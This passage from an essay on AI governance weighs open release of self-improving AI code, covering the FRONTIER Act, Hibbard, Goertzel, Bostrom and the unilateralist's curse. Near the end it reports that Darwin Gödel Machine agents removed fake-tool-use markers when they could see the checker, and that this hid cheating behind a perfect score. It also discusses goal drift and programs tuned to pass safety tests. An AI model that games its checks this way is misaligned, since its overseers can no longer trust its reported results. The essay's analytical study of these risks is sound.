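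The FRONTIER Act could go further. Its sponsors introduced it in July with requirements for incident reports and independent audits, and one of them said it focused on only a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The original plan also called for federal rules to replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

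By 1 December, Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws less strict than the bill. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for "recursive self-improvement", which they describe as AI systems helping to build new models with little human involvement. Trahan's Republican co-author hadn't agreed to the changes.

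These proposals would mostly inform the government about what large companies do internally. If auditors examined the scaffolds a company uses for its own AI research, some of the most capable self-improving code would get an outside review, and the company might think harder before publishing it. But a few students who wrote an equivalent program and connected it to a downloaded model would have no auditor and no model of their own to report. A law that covered them would have to define self-improving code by what it does rather than by how much computing went into a model, and apply before they uploaded the files.

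## The case for open release, and the replies

Votes, reviews and staged access all make publication slower or less likely. Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously object that secrecy is more dangerous than release, because it leaves a few people in control of a very powerful technology with no outsiders to check their work.

### What designers owe the public

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, compares designers of machines much more intelligent than people to elected officials, who act for voters, and company leaders, who act for owners. Such agents may serve themselves instead, and the usual protection is transparency. Hibbard argues that the designers are making decisions for all of humanity, whether they like it or not. He concludes that law and public opinion should treat them as humanity's agents, and that they should publish their source code.

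The weak step in this argument is the move from transparency to publishing source code. Shareholders can read a company's accounts without getting a copy of its products, but published code gives readers a working copy of the system as well as a record of what its designers did. The idea of agency also counts against acting alone. If a holder of self-improving code is humanity's agent, uploading it on their own judgment means making a huge decision for humanity without asking. Hibbard might accept some of this, since he wants a broad public movement and democratic governments to shape the rules.

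He admits that malicious or incompetent people could use open designs to build harmful AIs. He answers that benign and competent people should build better ones first and use them to stop the rest. He expects AI to progress gradually, which would give them time. Results so far are consistent with that, since HyperAgents levelled off within a few hundred rounds. But being ahead in general doesn't help the defenders much if one bad copy can do irreversible harm.

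Hibbard also rejects the comparison with nuclear and biological weapons, where secrecy has arguably helped. An elite that used such weapons would destroy wealth and lose its legitimacy, so it has a reason to hold back, whereas an elite that used AI selfishly would become more powerful. This is a good argument against letting one company or government keep a very powerful program to itself. It is much weaker when applied to ten research groups with a coding agent that fixes bugs.

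### Readers of code that keeps changing

Hibbard argues that if nobody can guarantee that an AI will stay friendly as it evolves, the next best thing is for as many intelligent people as possible to search its design for flaws. He would want publication even if someone had a proof that the AI would stay friendly, because proposed proofs often contain mistakes and readers could check that the program meets the proof's conditions.

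Suppose each reader has an independent 1% chance of noticing a particular flaw. If 300 people read the same file, the chance that at least one of them notices is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

Suppose the flaw appears later, after the program has rewritten itself on one user's computer. If only that user reads the new version, the chance of finding the flaw is back to 1%. Publishing self-improving code increases both the number of readers and the number of versions to read.

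Having many readers still helps find flaws in the parts of the code that every lineage inherits. If the program has a bad rule for accepting edits, all 300 people can see it in the first version.

Open release may help even more by letting many people run the code. Suppose that one lineage in a hundred loses its goal, and that anyone who checks a lineage will notice. A developer who runs ten lineages has about a 10% chance of seeing this. If 300 users run one lineage each, the chance that at least one of them sees it is about 95%. But by then, about three altered programs will be running on strangers' computers.

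A rich developer could run the 300 lineages privately. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's rates, testing them would cost at most about $120,000 on the cheaper benchmark, while 300 full runs on SWE-bench would cost about $6.6 million. A small group might not be able to afford either, so publication could be its only way to get the evidence.

Hibbard's own experience with open release was good. He released Vis5D, a 3-D visualization system, as open source in 1989, and none of his fears came true. He calls this evidence anecdotal, and it may not apply to self-improving AI, since Vis5D didn't rewrite its own code.

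### Open development and friendly AI

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, also think that nobody can guarantee a friendly AGI, so they look for ways to improve the odds. They find open development intuitively preferable but don't claim to prove that it is safer. A secret project could use some of their nine methods, such as giving the system stable goals.

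Goertzel and Pitt distrust self-appointed elites, and they cite the programmers' maxim "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". They add that secrecy is unreliable, because a member of the secret group may defect or outsiders may take the technology by force. A great deal of dangerous knowledge is already public, and terrorist groups make little use of it. Goertzel and Pitt think this is because people who join such groups tend to lack the skill to turn knowledge into working technology, though they admit that nobody can measure how much protection this gives. A coding agent probably weakens this protection, because it supplies engineering skill.

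In one of the nine methods, Goertzel and Pitt want the early stages of self-improvement to be slow, with people closely involved, and they want the system to have a strong built-in motivation to consult others before it changes itself. This seems sensible, but an open project can only provide these safeguards as defaults, because anyone who receives the code can change both the speed and the motivation.

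They also hope that a community of AGIs with similar ethics would correct any member that went wrong. They concede that this fails if one member suddenly becomes far more capable than the others. Bostrom adds, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), that AIs with the same code may all have the same flaw. Self-improving programs might grow different enough to catch each other's mistakes, but they would then find each other harder to understand.

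In a later defence of openness, *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Goertzel responds to Anthropic's call for the ability to pause AI development and OpenAI's call for the United States to lead it. He argues that a pause is enforceable only if advanced AI needs giant data centres that inspectors can find, and he expects it to run on ordinary, scattered computers. In that case, he argues, AI will spread whatever anyone decides, so the important question is which kind of open system is safest.

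Goertzel proposes building a network of AIs that people can inspect, with shared knowledge, reputations and collective rules, rather than simply uploading everything. He calls ordinary open weights (the published parameters of a model) "trivially forkable", because anyone can download them and train away the safety features. In his view, someone who copied the network's code would get only a fragment, which would fall behind as the network grew. Goertzel is building a system along these lines, called Hyperon, so he has a stake in the conclusion, and his argument relies on a network he hasn't finished.

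The *Mendel Gödel Machine* gives a rough idea of how much a fragment might lose. Its agents did much better when lineages could learn from each other, which supports Goertzel's belief that networks help. But isolated lineages still improved more than half as much as connected ones.

Goertzel acknowledges that a state might rebuild the network's advantages for itself, and that rich participants might take control of its governance. Most seriously, a terrorist group might be able to design a deadly bioweapon with a system only a tenth as intelligent as the network. He replies that secrecy wouldn't reliably prevent this either. By his standards, though, a much more capable version of HyperAgents would be a poor candidate for release. The existing release includes its evolved agents, so a separate copy loses very little, and the language model inside it is hard to inspect.

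### Monopolies and races

Bostrom separates the problem of making an AI do what its designers intend from the problem of getting its owners to use it for the common good. Openness may help with the second problem, because a small group is less likely to monopolize the benefits if everyone has the same code. But it may make the first problem harder, because a leading developer who shares everything loses the head start that would have given it time to work on safety.

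Suppose the safety controls take six months to build after the rest of the system is working. A developer a year ahead can build them and keep its lead, but one whose rivals have the same code would be overtaken. The same applies if the controls make the AI run a hundred times slower. With enough rivals, at least one will probably proceed without the controls.

Openness may not prevent a monopoly either. If the code is free, computing power and data determine who gets the most from it, and a large company can run thousands of lineages while a few students run one. Bostrom adds that if the last obstacle is a clever idea rather than hardware, openness could help a small group take control, since everyone else's published work would have brought the group to the final step. He thinks it is unclear which the obstacle will be.

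His argument about outside reviewers is more favourable to openness. People can deceive themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because they get more objective feedback about capability. This is especially true of self-improving code, where the loop measures capability in every round and may never measure safety. Outsiders may therefore contribute more to making a program safe than to making it powerful.

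Bostrom also suggests that openness carries less risk now than it will later. If dangerous AI is still far off, whatever a laboratory publishes today would have spread anyway by the time it mattered, so the laboratory could start open and close later. But he points out that a laboratory that can close at any time hasn't committed itself to sharing. Closing later may also be less effective for self-improving code. Ordinary code falls behind when its developers stop publishing updates, but a program that writes its own updates may not, especially if its users can connect it to stronger models.

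### When the lone dissenter was right

In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret American government history of the Vietnam War. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) discuss this as a case where acting alone did good, which poses a problem for their principle of conformity. In a passage quoted in *The Unilateralist’s Curse Is Mostly Good*, they concede that much progress began with "mavericks, dissidents, and visionaries", and that the world might not have been better off if everyone had followed their principle.

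They reply that the curse can be real and still have done good overall. It makes people act alone too often, but if other forces held people back too much, the two errors may have partly cancelled out.

David Hornbein, who published the LessWrong post on 13 April 2020, argues that this reply counts against them because the forces that held people back still exist. People conform, stay loyal to their friends, and fear losing money, promotion or their freedom, and a general principle of conformity would add to that pressure. Where caution is needed, as with weapons technology, Hornbein thinks the harms are already well known and well-meaning loners are a minor part of the problem. He wants people who oppose an action to argue from its specific harms.

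In the earlier example with ten holders, the right threshold was 1.5 if nothing else influenced the decision. But fear of disapproval could make each holder demand one unit more than they intended, or the rewards for publishing could make them accept one unit less.

| Existing pressure | Threshold in practice | Program worth −1 released | Program worth +1 missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 6.0% | 2.5% |
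| Against publishing | 2.5 | 0.2% | 50% |
| For publishing | 0.5 | 50% | practically never |

If people are already under pressure not to publish, Hornbein is right that adding the full correction wastes a lot of good work. But AI researchers are often under pressure to publish. Bostrom notes that they prefer employers who let them do so, because publishing builds their reputations, and that the most talented young researchers have the most to gain. Company employees who have signed secrecy agreements, by contrast, are under pressure not to publish. Hornbein's objection is therefore stronger for an employee with evidence of danger than for a student with a finished program and a paper to submit.

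Ellsberg was also probably not in the situation the model describes. A commenter on the LessWrong post points out that most of the people who kept the papers secret were involved in the conduct the papers revealed. Their silence therefore wasn't an honest judgment that publication would harm the public. Ellsberg could have corrected for the curse, ignored most of that silence as evidence, and still gone ahead.

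Another commenter warns that a large majority may reflect very little independent thought. Suppose ninety people repeat one expert's opinion, and five others independently reach the opposite conclusion. If the expert and the five are each right 75% of the time, and both answers were equally likely at the start, the odds are 81 to 1 that the five are right. A holder who learns that most colleagues oppose publication should ask how many of them examined the program themselves.

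The historical record is also a biased sample, because people are more likely to remember dissenters who turned out to be right. And the Pentagon Papers didn't change as they spread. One commenter thought that acting alone had been good in the past but that technology has changed this, and another replied that people in every age could say the same. That reply is fair to a general claim about modern technology, but it doesn't address the specific worry about programs that people can't withdraw and that keep changing after release.

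### Warnings that one person can block

Hornbein's list of admirable dissenters includes Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands to prevent deadly infections. He was a lone dissenter trying to spread a safety measure, and the danger was that others would reject it. When several people must all approve a publication, the curse is reversed, because the most pessimistic person decides. Armstrong says people who could each block a project should correct for this by raising their estimates of the project's benefit.

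For example, suppose researchers at a company find that a self-improving program lost its original goal after 300 rounds. They want to warn other developers, but a lawyer, a press officer, a security chief and a research director must each approve the report. Publishing it would be worth +1 to the world. All four are trying to do what is best for everyone, and each blocks the report if they estimate its value to be below zero. They will suppress it 49.9% of the time.

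If reports are as likely to be harmful as good, like the programs in the earlier threshold example, each of the four should block a report only if their estimate is below −1. The chance of suppressing this one then falls to 8.8%, and a report worth −1 would get through only about 6% of the time. Real lawyers and press officers also have to protect the company, so the 8.8% figure may be too low.

A blocked warning may still become public if another team finds the same problem. But evidence about a private program may exist only inside one company, in which case a single veto can hide it completely.

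Blocking a warning can also be right. Hornbein's list includes Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a missile alarm false and reported it as a malfunction. Petrov had minutes to decide, and passing on a false alarm might have started a nuclear war, whereas a company that receives a report of goal drift usually has time to check it.

Sharing is especially valuable when one discovery can help everyone. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would make countries more secretive and less able to cooperate on safety. Collaboration, they say, would make it more likely that whoever first deploys a superintelligent AI knows how to align it. Suppose ten laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of finding a method that works in time. If they keep their results to themselves, the first to deploy has a 10% chance of having one. If they share, the chance is

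1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

Although one mistake among many holders of hazardous code is enough to cause harm, having more participants is an advantage in safety research because one success is enough to help everyone.

This assumes that the method works on other laboratories' systems and that those laboratories can recognise a good method. An overconfident laboratory could publish a method that doesn't work, and others might rely on it. That would be another instance of the unilateralist's curse, although publication also lets other people find the fault before they use the method.

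A more specific problem with a test for goal drift is that developers can tune their programs to pass it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents more often removed the markers that revealed fake tool use when they could see the function that checked for those markers. A laboratory could publish the design of its test and some sample questions but keep the other questions private. Other laboratories could then write their own questions, and no developer could prepare a program for all of them.

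### Publishing everything except the loop

A holder could publish the program's goals, its test results, the tests or an outside audit, and withhold the loop that makes the program edit itself. Bostrom favours much of this. To him, openness about safety techniques seems "unambiguously good" if it doesn't reveal too much else, and openness about goals and governance is generally welcome because it builds trust between rivals. He is less sure about openness about capabilities, which helps society prepare but may intensify a race. Others can learn that a self-improving program is worth building just from an announcement that one works.

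Partial publication preserves much of the transparency that Hibbard wants, since the public could learn what the designers were trying to do and an auditor could check whether they were doing it. It is less useful for finding errors. If the Darwin Gödel Machine's developers had published only agent 114's score, readers would have seen a perfect result and missed the cheating, which was visible only in the edits. The developers could have published those two edits without the loop, but readers would then have had to trust that they had chosen the right ones.

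An audit also goes out of date. A program that an auditor approves in March may be quite different by April, so the auditor would have to keep repeating the audit or examine the rules by which the program accepts edits. Even good rules wouldn't be enough, since the program might be able to change them.

Withholding code may hurt safety research most by shutting out researchers whom nobody thought to invite. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used the public code of OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine in their study of unsafe edits. If that code had been private, they would have needed permission to use it or had to write substitutes, and a developer who feared criticism could have refused to help. Letting researchers run the self-improvement loop on the developer's machines would restore some of the benefit of open release, particularly if someone other than the developer decided who got access.

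Partial publication, such as releasing an audit or a table of results, does almost nothing to prevent a monopoly because it gives others no code to run. The holder could let everyone use the agents through a website, which would spread the benefits without releasing the self-improvement code. But the holder could raise the price or shut the website down at any time, so people who mainly fear that a few companies will control AI have little reason to accept this compromise.
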